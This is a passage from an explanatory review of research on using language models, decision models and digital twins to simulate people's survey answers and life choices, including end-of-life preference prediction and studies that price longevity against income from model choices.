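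The main test used small or inexpensive models. Larger ones, including GPT-5.4, did slightly better than the random draws on the election survey, and all six original models improved when they were given all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers. None of these models beat the copula. The researchers did not test detailed backstories or models trained on survey data, either of which might do better.

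The models failed in two ways. Some, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced simulated people close to the typical respondent, so unusual respondents had no counterpart. Others, such as GPT-5.4 nano, produced some people on the election survey whose combinations of answers were unlike those of anyone in the human sample.

### Four recurrent errors

An invented survey shows how these errors look in the data. Nurses rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to move four hours away for a better job. In the last row, each pair gives that rating first, then how much the nurse wants to live near her parents.

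| Error | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little spread | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| Exaggerated group differences | Under 40: 3, 5, 6, 8<br>Over 40: 2, 4, 5, 7 | Under 40: 7, 7, 8, 8<br>Over 40: 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Flattened minority | Trained abroad: 1, 4, 8, 9 | Trained abroad: 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Correct averages, wrong correlations | (9, 1), (7, 3), (3, 7), (1, 9) | (9, 7), (7, 1), (3, 9), (1, 3) |

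In the first row, both samples average 5, but the simulated one doesn't include the nurse who would never move or the one who would leave tomorrow. This is partly because instruction-tuned models tend to give the same answer every time they receive the same persona.

That tendency also helps explain the second row of the table, where the gap between the age groups is one point among real people and five points in the simulation. If every simulated 32-year-old nurse gives the same answer, answers vary only because the descriptions do, and age appears to account for almost all of that variation. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of caricature, in which simulations exaggerate a group's stereotypical traits and lose the differences within it.

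In the third row, the model gave the same answer for all the nurses who had already moved country, apparently on the assumption that they would happily move again. If few nurses had trained abroad, this mistake would barely change the overall average. Accuracy also varies between groups in real samples. Lam and colleagues cite a Singaporean study in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

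The error in the last row is the hardest to detect. The simulated sample exactly matches the real proportions of answers to each question, but not how each person's answers go together. Real nurses who want to live near their parents are unwilling to move. In the simulated sample the two answers are unrelated, so one nurse is eager to move and also wants to live near their parents.

For life choices, the loss of spread and the wrong correlations matter most. When more people make the same choice, an algorithm that infers values from choices infers a stronger preference. If 27 of 100 real nurses would retrain as teachers but only two of 100 simulated nurses would, the inferred preference for nursing rises from about 1.0 to 3.9 units of noise, and the simulated data leave out nearly all the people who would have been happier teaching.

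Wrong correlations between simulated answers distort the trade-offs an algorithm learns from them. Choosing a career also means choosing where to live, how much time to spend with one's family and how much financial risk to take, so the algorithm has to learn which of these a person would give up for another. A researcher could find and correct a wrong average with a small survey of real nurses, but Kumagae and Kaneko's adjustment shows that correcting each question separately does not correct the correlations between answers.

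When an assistant uses the results to advise individuals, exaggerated group differences do more damage than flattening, since the assistant would steer a 55-year-old woman away from a move because of her age. Flattening harms fewer people, but they may be those with the fewest real records to correct the error.

### Models built to choose

If language models' answers vary too little, decision models might do better. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers sell these models for tasks such as sorting customer requests. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten of them with eight language models. They focused particularly on four "frontier" models that score highest on general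 tests of decision-making: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity.

The first comparison used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, which asks American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%. Each question has seven possible answers, such as cutting spending or borrowing the whole amount. The researchers gave the models personas based on 1,000 real households. All four frontier decision models came closer to the distribution of human answers than any language model did. Most of the language models concentrated so heavily on a few answers that spreading the probability equally over all seven would have been more accurate. Neither kind of model was clearly better at picking typical answers.

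The results were more mixed in classic economic games, such as one where a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. The decision models again had the more realistic spread of answers, but every language model was better at giving typical answers. People's choices in some of these games were spread quite evenly, so a prediction that simply spread choices equally was hard to beat. The frontier decision models did only slightly better than that prediction, and Jev did worse.

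The third comparison came closest to a life choice. In a 2017 field experiment by Mas and Pallais, people applying for call-centre work chose between a standard 40-hour week in an office and a different arrangement, such as working from home or choosing their own hours. Mas and Pallais varied the gap in pay between the two, so an applicant might choose between $19 an hour in the office and $16.50 at home. This let them estimate what share of applicants would accept each pay cut in return for flexibility.

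Among real applicants, that share changed gradually with the pay gap, because some people cared a great deal about working from home and others hardly at all. The frontier decision models reproduced this gradual change, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other, as if every applicant put the same dollar value on working from home. Averaged over five working arrangements, the best decision model's curve differed from the human curve by $1.14 an hour, compared with $1.55 for the best language model.

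Mas and Pallais estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random. Saxena and colleagues removed this effect from the human curve before comparing it with the models' curves. Nearly all the models showed little or no inattention, which is an advantage for learning values because random choices don't show what a person wants from a job.

Like the percentages that language models write out for a persona, the gradual curve could reflect either firm differences between applicants or a single applicant's doubts. These results do not show which explanation is correct, and the designers of an algorithm meant to help individual applicants would need to know.

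Saxena and colleagues also warn that their results probably suffer from data contamination, because developers trained both kinds of model after the surveys and experiments had become public. The training data may have included accounts of the call-centre study. The researchers point to Ashokkumar and colleagues' success with unpublished studies as partial reassurance, but that work tested only how well language models predict the effects of survey experiments on people, not decision models or choices between jobs. Saxena and colleagues call for tests on unpublished choice experiments and on people from a wider range of cultures.

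## Can a simulated person predict what one particular person would choose?

A simulated sample can match a group's overall answers while getting individual people's answers wrong. An assistant advising one nurse needs individual fidelity, meaning that the simulated nurse answers as the real one would. The usual way to attempt this is with a digital twin, a simulated person built from data about one real individual. Researchers test the twin by asking it and the real person the same questions.

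### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

People do not always give the same answer twice. A nurse who says she is fairly satisfied with her job may say "very satisfied" two weeks later, and no simulated twin could match both answers. Researchers therefore divide the twin's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers (test-retest consistency) and call the result normalised accuracy.

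Suppose the nurse answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her simulated twin matches 68 of her original answers. Its normalised accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 85%, although it got 32 answers wrong. A less consistent colleague gives the same answer to 60 questions, and her twin matches 51 of her original answers. Its normalised accuracy is also 85%, although it got 49 answers wrong.

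Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency treats that consistency as the best possible score, which is only roughly right. If a nurse would say yes on 80% of days and no on the others, her answers on two random days would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always said yes would match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

### Twins made from interviews

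The best-known twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing. To make a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later.

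In the first version of the study, the twins matched 68.9% of the participants' survey answers, and the participants repeated 81.3% of their own answers when they retook the survey. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second. On that same measure, twins that had only a person's age, gender, race and political outlook scored 71%.

The team revised the study in 2026, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Some twins now also received the participant's other survey answers. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency.

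| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 85% therefore does not mean that a twin is right 85% of the time, or that it captures 85% of the differences between people. Someone who knew nothing about the participants could score 75% by predicting the most common answer for everyone. A more informative scale would run from that baseline to the participants' own consistency, a range of 20.2 points. Predictions based on demographics cover about 5% of that range, those based on the interview cover half, and those based on both the interview and survey answers cover two-thirds.

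Covering half the distance is a substantial result, and the researchers examined how the twins did it. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the transcript was unnecessary, since twins still matched 67.1% of answers after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of it.

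Interviews also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between predicted and actual traits was 0.83 when predictions were based on interviews and 0.73 when they were based on demographics. Participants' own scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.95.

The interviews did not help with the economic games, in which players made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to trust a stranger with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview twins' choices were off by 0.28 on average and the demographic twins' by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone was also off by 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute this to the twins' tendency to play more rationally than people do. They also suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on them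 when money or reputation is at stake. This is the study's most worrying result for learning values from choices, because the games were the part in which participants' choices could cost them money.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Twins facing unfamiliar questions

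A much larger set of tests gave less encouraging results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing news, and 1,784 took part. Digital twins, each made by giving GPT-4.1 one person's earlier answers, took part in the same studies, which measured 164 outcomes.

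The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the response scale. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
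|---|---:|---:|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using the full record instead of demographics improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It also raised the correlation, but only to about the level found between height and intelligence. The full-record twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. The average distances were 0.175 and 0.252 of the scale, respectively.

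These results look so different from the interview study's partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues originally took one participant at a time and compared answers across questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across participants. An invented example with two nurses, whose twins give identical answers, shows how much the difference matters.

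| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Nurse A | Nurse B | Both twins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How worthwhile is nursing? | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| How willing are you to move for a better job? | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| How much would you like to retrain as a teacher? | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Across the three questions, the twins' answers correlate at 0.97 with Nurse A's and 0.91 with Nurse B's because both nurses prefer staying in nursing to leaving it. But the twins' answers don't show which nurse is more willing to move, so the twins score zero on the mega-study's measure.

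The direction of the correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because the interview twins also matched many more exact answers than demographic twins did. The subject matter probably explains much of the rest. Park and colleagues' twins predicted social attitudes from interviews about people's lives and from other answers in the same survey. In the mega-study, twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality and reasoning tests. A newer model may also have helped the interview twins, although Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did clearly better than GPT-4.1.

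The revised interview study repeated one of the mega-study's comparisons. Twins built from demographic data agreed with a generic simulated person on 75% of survey answers and with the real person on 61%. Twins built from both interview and survey answers agreed with the generic person on 64% and with the real person on 73%. A twin can therefore resemble the person it simulates more than it resembles the underlying model, at least on questions close to what that person has already discussed.

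The mega-study's twins also knew more than real people would, as did Aher and colleagues' simulated participants, most of whom knew the exact melting point of aluminium. This would mislead an algorithm that learns values from choices. For example, a nurse might be wrong about schools' hiring rules, while the nurse's twin knows the real rules and applies to retrain. The twins also reproduced a classic experiment in which people stick with the default option, but did not show the effect in a newly designed version. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

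### How much of the person is missing

A weak correlation could mean that twins miss real differences between people, or that people's answers are mostly noise. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguished these possibilities using 49 questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They first subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. If nurses on average rate their willingness to move at 4 and one nurse answers 7, her deviation is +3. They then estimated how much of the variation in these deviations persisted across the two occasions.

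About 61% of it did. Only 6 of those percentage points came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 55 were specific to the question, as when a nurse is unusually willing to move but unusually reluctant to retrain. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while language-model twins, which had not seen those answers, recovered about 10%. Most of what the twins missed was therefore real differences in people's preferences, which an algorithm needs to learn one person's values.

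In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The average has an advantage in this comparison because, like Kumagae and Kaneko's random draws, it depends on real answers to the same questions. In Park and colleagues' study, however, the interview twins beat the most common answer by ten points.

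The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations on ten questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions, even though people's answers were about equally stable in both sets. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on human answers. It produced 93% of the human spread, up from 63%, but recovered less of the question-specific part, 1.7 points instead of 4.3. Like Centaur, it gave a realistic variety of answers but often assigned them to the wrong people.

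If twins do not answer as the people they copy would, they may be answering as a typical person of the same description. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this idea with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about a real respondent, including age, income, health and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much tradition or adventure mattered to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as these personas, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

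The researchers also fit a regression to the real answers to estimate the expected answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated with this expected answer at 0.59 and 0.55, but with the real person's answer at only 0.28 and 0.26. The expected answer correlated with the real person's answer at 0.44, so the regression predicted individuals better than either model did from the same 31 facts.

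A profile determines a simulated person's answers far more than a real person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in human answers and about 70% of the variation in each model's. Repeating the questions to GPT-5-mini made up little of the difference, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile didn't explain.

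The regression's success suggests that descriptions may contain more information than language models use. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for this. Its dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns 93,279 people's answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads up to 200 of one person's statements and predicts which side that person takes on 39 other questions.

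GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics and 63.5% with 200 statements. Always choosing the majority's answer would have been right 65.0% of the time. Taking the majority answer among only the people whose statements most resembled the target person's raised accuracy to 73.7%, so the statements were more informative than GPT-4o's results suggest. A small Llama model trained on the dataset reached 74.7%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might make better use of the statements.

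These better methods all learned from other people's answers to the target question, so, like Cross-Centaur, they need data on similar choices. Without such data, the most promising approach is to interview the nurse about her parents, her work and her earlier decisions to move or stay, rather than give her another personality test.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Such predictions have a practical use in medicine. Suppose the nurse's father has a severe stroke and cannot say whether he wants a ventilator. In many countries, his family should choose what he would have chosen, a principle called substituted judgment. If they cannot tell what that is, they should choose what is best for him. He could have recorded his wishes in an advance directive. However, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the debate,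 notes that most people never write one and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, even close relatives rarely predict more than 68% of patients' choices correctly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance. On a yes-or-no question, 68% accuracy is better than chance, but if 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, always guessing refusal would be more accurate. Relatives also find the responsibility very stressful, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which defends the use of algorithms.

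The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to survey many people about their circumstances, values and wishes in imagined medical situations, and to predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Rid and Wendler thought that such a model could do at least as well as relatives for an average person, but the father may not be an average person.

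Researchers built the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences only recently. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a proof of concept that compared several machine-learning techniques, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a population survey of health and ageing rather than the private record of a patient's life.

Critics of the original idea object that a decision about the father's care should rest on his own values, not on what people of his age, race and income tend to want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) respond to this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a digital twin of the patient, which they call a P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material the patient has left behind, such as social media posts. They consider it technically feasible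 and ethically desirable.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 reply, states the main objection in its title. Research on digital twins shows why this dilemma is hard to escape. If the father once wrote that he would never want a ventilator, his family can read that for themselves. If he wrote only about football and his grandchildren, a model is likely to fall back on what men like him usually say. But some cases fall between these extremes. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants had stated the answers to some questions, and a model could infer the answers to about four times as many others. The father's messages about his own mother's last months might support that kind of inference, and a model could find them among thousands of others when his family could not.

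We don't yet know whether a P4 would predict patients' choices better than relatives do, since *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show how AI predictions compare with theirs. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their own preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Dividing a predictor's accuracy by patients' consistency would be dangerous here. If only 70% of patients still held their earlier view, relatives who were right 68% of the time would have a normalised accuracy of 97% but would still choose wrongly for almost one patient in three.

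Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* observes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model that learned this pattern could mistake a patient's distrust of hospitals for a wish to receive every possible treatment. The paper predicts that models trained on a particular patient's data would do much better, but the mega-study's twins relied heavily on demographics even when they had 500 of a person's answers, which gives reason to doubt that prediction.

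*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that his family should act on the answer. An algorithm can help only with the factual question, however accurate its predictions. In some societies, families expect to make such decisions together. A father who shared that expectation might have wanted his daughter and her sister to decide, whatever a model predicted about the ventilator.

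## Do language models value whole lives as people do?

A model that cannot predict one person's choices might still predict how much income people would, on average, give up for a longer life, an easier job or a happier family. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and a large sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves.

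### Choosing between finished lives

Economists usually estimate how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, the people who take them may not be typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided these problems by describing lives that had already ended. The reader knows how each life turned out, so a mistaken belief about the future can't distort the choice, as it did for the nurse who thought schools would never hire her.

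In one sample choice between two lives, the first person has a spouse, meaningful but stressful work and a joint income of $124,000, goes through a failed adoption, and dies of pancreatic cancer at 79. The second is a folk musician who tours with her siblings on $83,000 a year, never marries, and dies of meningitis at 73. The researchers published four summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning about this pair, and all four favoured the married life.

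A research assistant wrote the 28 template stories, half about women and half about men, before language models were widely available. Each runs to several paragraphs and covers work, family, friends, hobbies and the cause of death. The researchers paired people of the same sex whose usual incomes differed by no more than a factor of five, and varied five details at random:

- age at death, between 60 and 90
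- household income, from a third below to a third above a typical figure for the occupation
- year of birth, which follows from the age at death and a year of death between 2000 and 2019
- a sentence about hardship at work, such as the musician's tense arguments with her siblings, which appeared in one story in a quarter of pairs
- a sentence about good health before the final illness, added in the same way

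Chance alone decides these details, so researchers can isolate the effect of each one. If more people choose the musician's life when she dies at 85 than when she dies at 65, the extra years must be the reason.

The human respondents came from Prolific, an online survey panel, in March and April 2025. Each made six choices, and most made six more about four weeks later, including one pair they had already seen. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks for AI-generated answers, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They weighted these respondents to match the adult population.

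GPT-5.4 then chose from the same pairs. The prompt described it only as an adult American. In the direct version it had to reply at once with A or B, and in the reasoned version it could think first.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-5.4 before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have memorised those results. Chandra, Schwartzstein and colleagues had publicly registered the survey design for *Living Large or Long* (2025) in advance, but the registration contained no answers. GPT-5.4's training data may still have included older estimates of what a year of life is worth, which could have given it a rough exchange rate between income and longevity.

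Abdel Haq and colleagues call their hypothesis the revelation conjecture. In its weakest form, it holds that values estimated from a model's choices carry some information about values estimated from people's choices. In its strongest form, the two estimates are equal apart from sampling error. The conjecture does not require the model to understand people or reproduce the spread of their answers. Each version applies to one population, one set of choices and one method of estimation. Even if a version were true for American adults choosing between imaginary lives, it might be false for Danes, or for people whose choices have real consequences for them.

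### Why the model predicts better than another person

Two Americans who see the same pair of lives choose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agrees with a randomly chosen American more often than that. The researchers report agreement as a correlation, which here equals the share of choices that match minus the share that differ, because each life has about an even chance of being chosen.

| Comparison | Same choice | Correlation |
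|---|---:|---:|
| Two different people | 61% | 0.22 |
| A person and GPT-5.4, direct | 66% | 0.33 |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoned | 68% | 0.36 |
| The same person four weeks later | 74% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 asked again, direct | 92% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 asked again, reasoned | 94% | 0.88 |

The researchers warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know themselves. Another person's choice is a poor guide partly because that person sometimes answers carelessly and partly because they may want a different life. Given a few assumptions, the correlations in the table can separate these two causes.

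Suppose each person has a fixed preference within each pair, follows it with probability 1 − ν, and otherwise tosses a coin. Two answers from the same person are correlated only if both follow the preference, so the correlation is (1 − ν)². Setting this to 0.489 gives a ν of about 0.30, so people answered as if they were choosing at random about 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for the direct model and 6% for the reasoned one.

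This is a cruder account of noise than the softmax rule, under which people choose less consistently when two options are close in value. Here the rate of random choice is the same for every pair. A real change of mind within the four weeks also counts as noise.

Real disagreement explains the remaining gap between 0.49 and 0.22. If a share q of people truly prefer one life in a pair, the true preferences of two random people match more often than they clash by a margin of (2q − 1)², which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people split evenly. Coin-tossing multiplies this margin by the same 0.489, so the average margin in true preferences across pairs of lives must be 0.217 divided by 0.489, or 0.44. To turn that average into shares of people, the researchers assumed that q varies between pairs according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve running from 0 to 1. The curve that matches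 this average implies that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Coin-tossing narrows the observed split to 71 to 29.

If a model's preference always matched the majority's, its correlation with a random person would be the product of three numbers: how reliably the person follows their own preference (0.699), how reliably the model follows its own (0.912 for direct answers), and the average gap between the majority and minority shares (0.80 − 0.20, or 0.59 before rounding). The product is 0.38 for direct answers and 0.39 for reasoned ones. The actual correlations, 0.33 and 0.36, are not far below these ceilings.

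Dividing each actual correlation by its ceiling gives 86% and 92%, which the researchers call the majority following rate. The name is slightly misleading because the model agrees with the majority more often than these rates suggest. The researchers describe the rate as how often the model correctly infers the majority's preference, but their appendix assumes that when the model fails to do so, it picks a life at random and still matches the majority's choice half the time. The model's underlying preference would therefore match the majority's in about 93% and 96% of pairs. Both majority following rates are also imprecise. The direct rate of 86% has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 63% to 100%.

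The model therefore predicts well because it consistently estimates what most people want, whereas a single respondent's answers are a noisy measure of that person's own preferences. The same correlation determines how many human answers a researcher could avoid collecting by using a model.

### The price of a longer life

To learn a reward function, an algorithm needs to know how income, years of life and everything else trade off against each other, whereas predicting a choice only requires knowing which of two lives is more popular. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated these trade-offs with a regression that explains each choice by the differences between the two stories. The regression gives a weight to each of the five random details and a fixed value to each template for the rest of the life it describes. The next table shows the weights from the language model's choices as multiples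 of those from people's choices.

| Difference between the stories | Direct | Reasoned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Good health | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Year of birth | 2.37 | 0.66 |
| Appearing first | −5.15 | 1.68 |

Dividing a weight by the weight on income expresses it relative to income. For direct answers, 1.84 divided by 1.27 is 1.45, so the weight on longevity relative to income is about 45% higher in the model's choices than in people's. For hardship, 0.87 divided by 1.27 is 0.69, so the relative weight is about 31% lower. The division also cancels out noise, because a respondent who chooses at random a fifth of the time shrinks every weight by a fifth, which does not change the ratios.

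The reasoned model's price for longevity is 2.27 times the human one, and its price for hardship is 1.75 times the human one. So if people would give up 10% of their income to live to 84 instead of 80, the reasoned model's choices would imply giving up about 21%, and the direct model's about 14%.

The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the direct model's prices equal people's, but this does not show that they are equal. The 95% confidence interval for longevity runs from 2% below the human price to 91% above it, and the interval for hardship runs from 66% below to 3% above. For the reasoned model, they could reject equality on longevity. They could not compare prices for good health or year of birth, because the human responses to them were too weak and noisy to give a price.

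The fixed values of the templates are more encouraging, and they matter more for choosing a career or a spouse. They capture what people thought of the musician's touring, her siblings and her lack of a marriage, separately from her income, her age at death and the other random details. The researchers expressed each template's value in units of income. Across the 28 templates, people's values explained 84% of the variation in the direct model's values. The slope was 1.00, so when people valued one life more than another by a given amount of income, the model's values differed by about the same amount on average. The researchers think so exact a match is probably luck, and the slope's confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. For reasoned answers, the slope was 1.28 and people's values explained 58% of the variation.

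Since there are only 28 templates and each combines dozens of facts, no one can tell from these values how much of a life's appeal came from the marriage, the children or the work. A model could undervalue children, overvalue marriage and still match people on most of the stories.

### Better predictions, worse prices

Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of people's choices but moved its trade-offs, such as income against years of life, further from theirs. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, which helps in predicting which life people will prefer, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition. Someone who selected a model for its accuracy in predicting choices would therefore have picked the version with the worse reward function.

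Results for six other OpenAI models support this. The prices in this table are based on unrounded weights, so they differ slightly from those calculated above.

| Model | Correlation with people | Longevity price | Hardship price | Order effect (people = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% | 1.68 |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% | 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% | 0.42 |
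| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% | −5.15 |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% | −4.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% | 3.45 |

The smallest models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, did worst at predicting choices and badly undervalued longevity. But GPT-4o matched both human prices most closely, even though it is an older model and predicted choices less well than GPT-5.4. Its intervals are wide too, and the close match may be due to chance. Still, the models' estimates of what a longer life is worth to Americans ranged from about a quarter of the human price to more than twice it, and without the human data no one could have known which to believe.

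The last column shows position bias, which is unrelated to values. People slightly favoured the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4's direct answers favoured the second, with an effect five times as strong. The researchers had labelled the stories A and B because those labels produced less bias in tests on GPT-4o than numbers or the letters X and Y, but they did not prevent the bias in the newer model.

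The order of the stories does not distort the average prices much, because it was random and the regression controls for it, but it matters more for single answers. In the tests on GPT-4o, swapping the stories changed the model's stated probability by about 11 percentage points when it was at least 80% sure, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% sure. The nurse's decision about her parents is likely to be close, so a simulated nurse's answer could depend on which option came first.

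One of the researchers' early trials suggests that GPT-4o takes account of income and lifespan rather than merely picking the story that sounds more pleasant. They kept one life fixed, gave the other 100 combinations of income and age at death, and put each combination to the model 50 times. Across three pairs of stories, they collected 15,000 answers, far more than they could ask of any person. The probability of choosing the second life generally rose with both its income and its length, though less steadily for some pairs than for others.

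### Telling the model who is choosing

A model that always predicted the majority preference would still be wrong about one person in five. Personal information could in principle help a great deal. On the researchers' assumptions, a model given each respondent's own preference, and as consistent as the direct version, would reach a correlation of 0.64 (0.699 × 0.912), compared with the 0.38 possible from the majority preference alone.

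Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with descriptions of the respondents. One version gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Another added their answers to eight questions about attitudes that seem directly relevant, such as how important a long life is to them, how willing they are to work extra for more pay, and whether they would accept fewer luxuries to live longer.

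Adding demographics and attitude answers did not help much. The direct model's correlation with people's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with demographics and to 0.356 with attitudes as well. The reasoned model's rose from 0.356 to 0.360 with demographics, then fell to 0.331 when attitudes were added. Estimated prices improved in some cases and worsened in others. With the attitude answers, the reasoned model's slope for the value of whole life stories dropped from 1.28 to 0.41.

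The descriptions changed many of GPT-5.4's answers without bringing them much closer to those of the people described. Its direct choices with both kinds of information correlated with its original choices at 0.65, compared with 0.83 when it answered the same prompt again.

The researchers suggest that models may never learn how a person's characteristics relate to their preferences, because much of their training text contains little information about who wrote it. It is also possible that the eight attitudes do not predict people's choices between lives very well. Evidence from other surveys suggests that models fail to use some of the information they are given. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could explain 2.2% of people's departures from the average answer when given demographics, and 4.4% when given a full record of earlier answers. A simple regression using the same records explained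 9.0%, but it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

This limits a use that Abdel Haq and colleagues propose for the method, which is studying people nobody can survey, such as past generations who left written traces. They say that the model's answers derive their credibility from comparison with human data, but there is no such data for the dead. If describing a living American barely improves the model's answers, it is hard to be confident that describing a Victorian mill worker would help.

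### Jobs, partners and everyday dilemmas

People choosing between imaginary biographies don't have to live with their choices, so tests against real decisions are especially valuable. Saxena and colleagues used a call-centre experiment in which applicants believed they were choosing the terms of an actual job. Of the language models, GPT-6 Sol matched the applicants best, with an average error of about $1.55 an hour. Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by about $1.65 and Gemini 4 Argon by about $1.80, although Argon is among the strongest models available and costs twenty times as much as Haiku. As with the life stories, more capable models were not reliably better at predicting what people want. Saxena and colleagues note that advanced models often behave more rationally than people do in economic tests.

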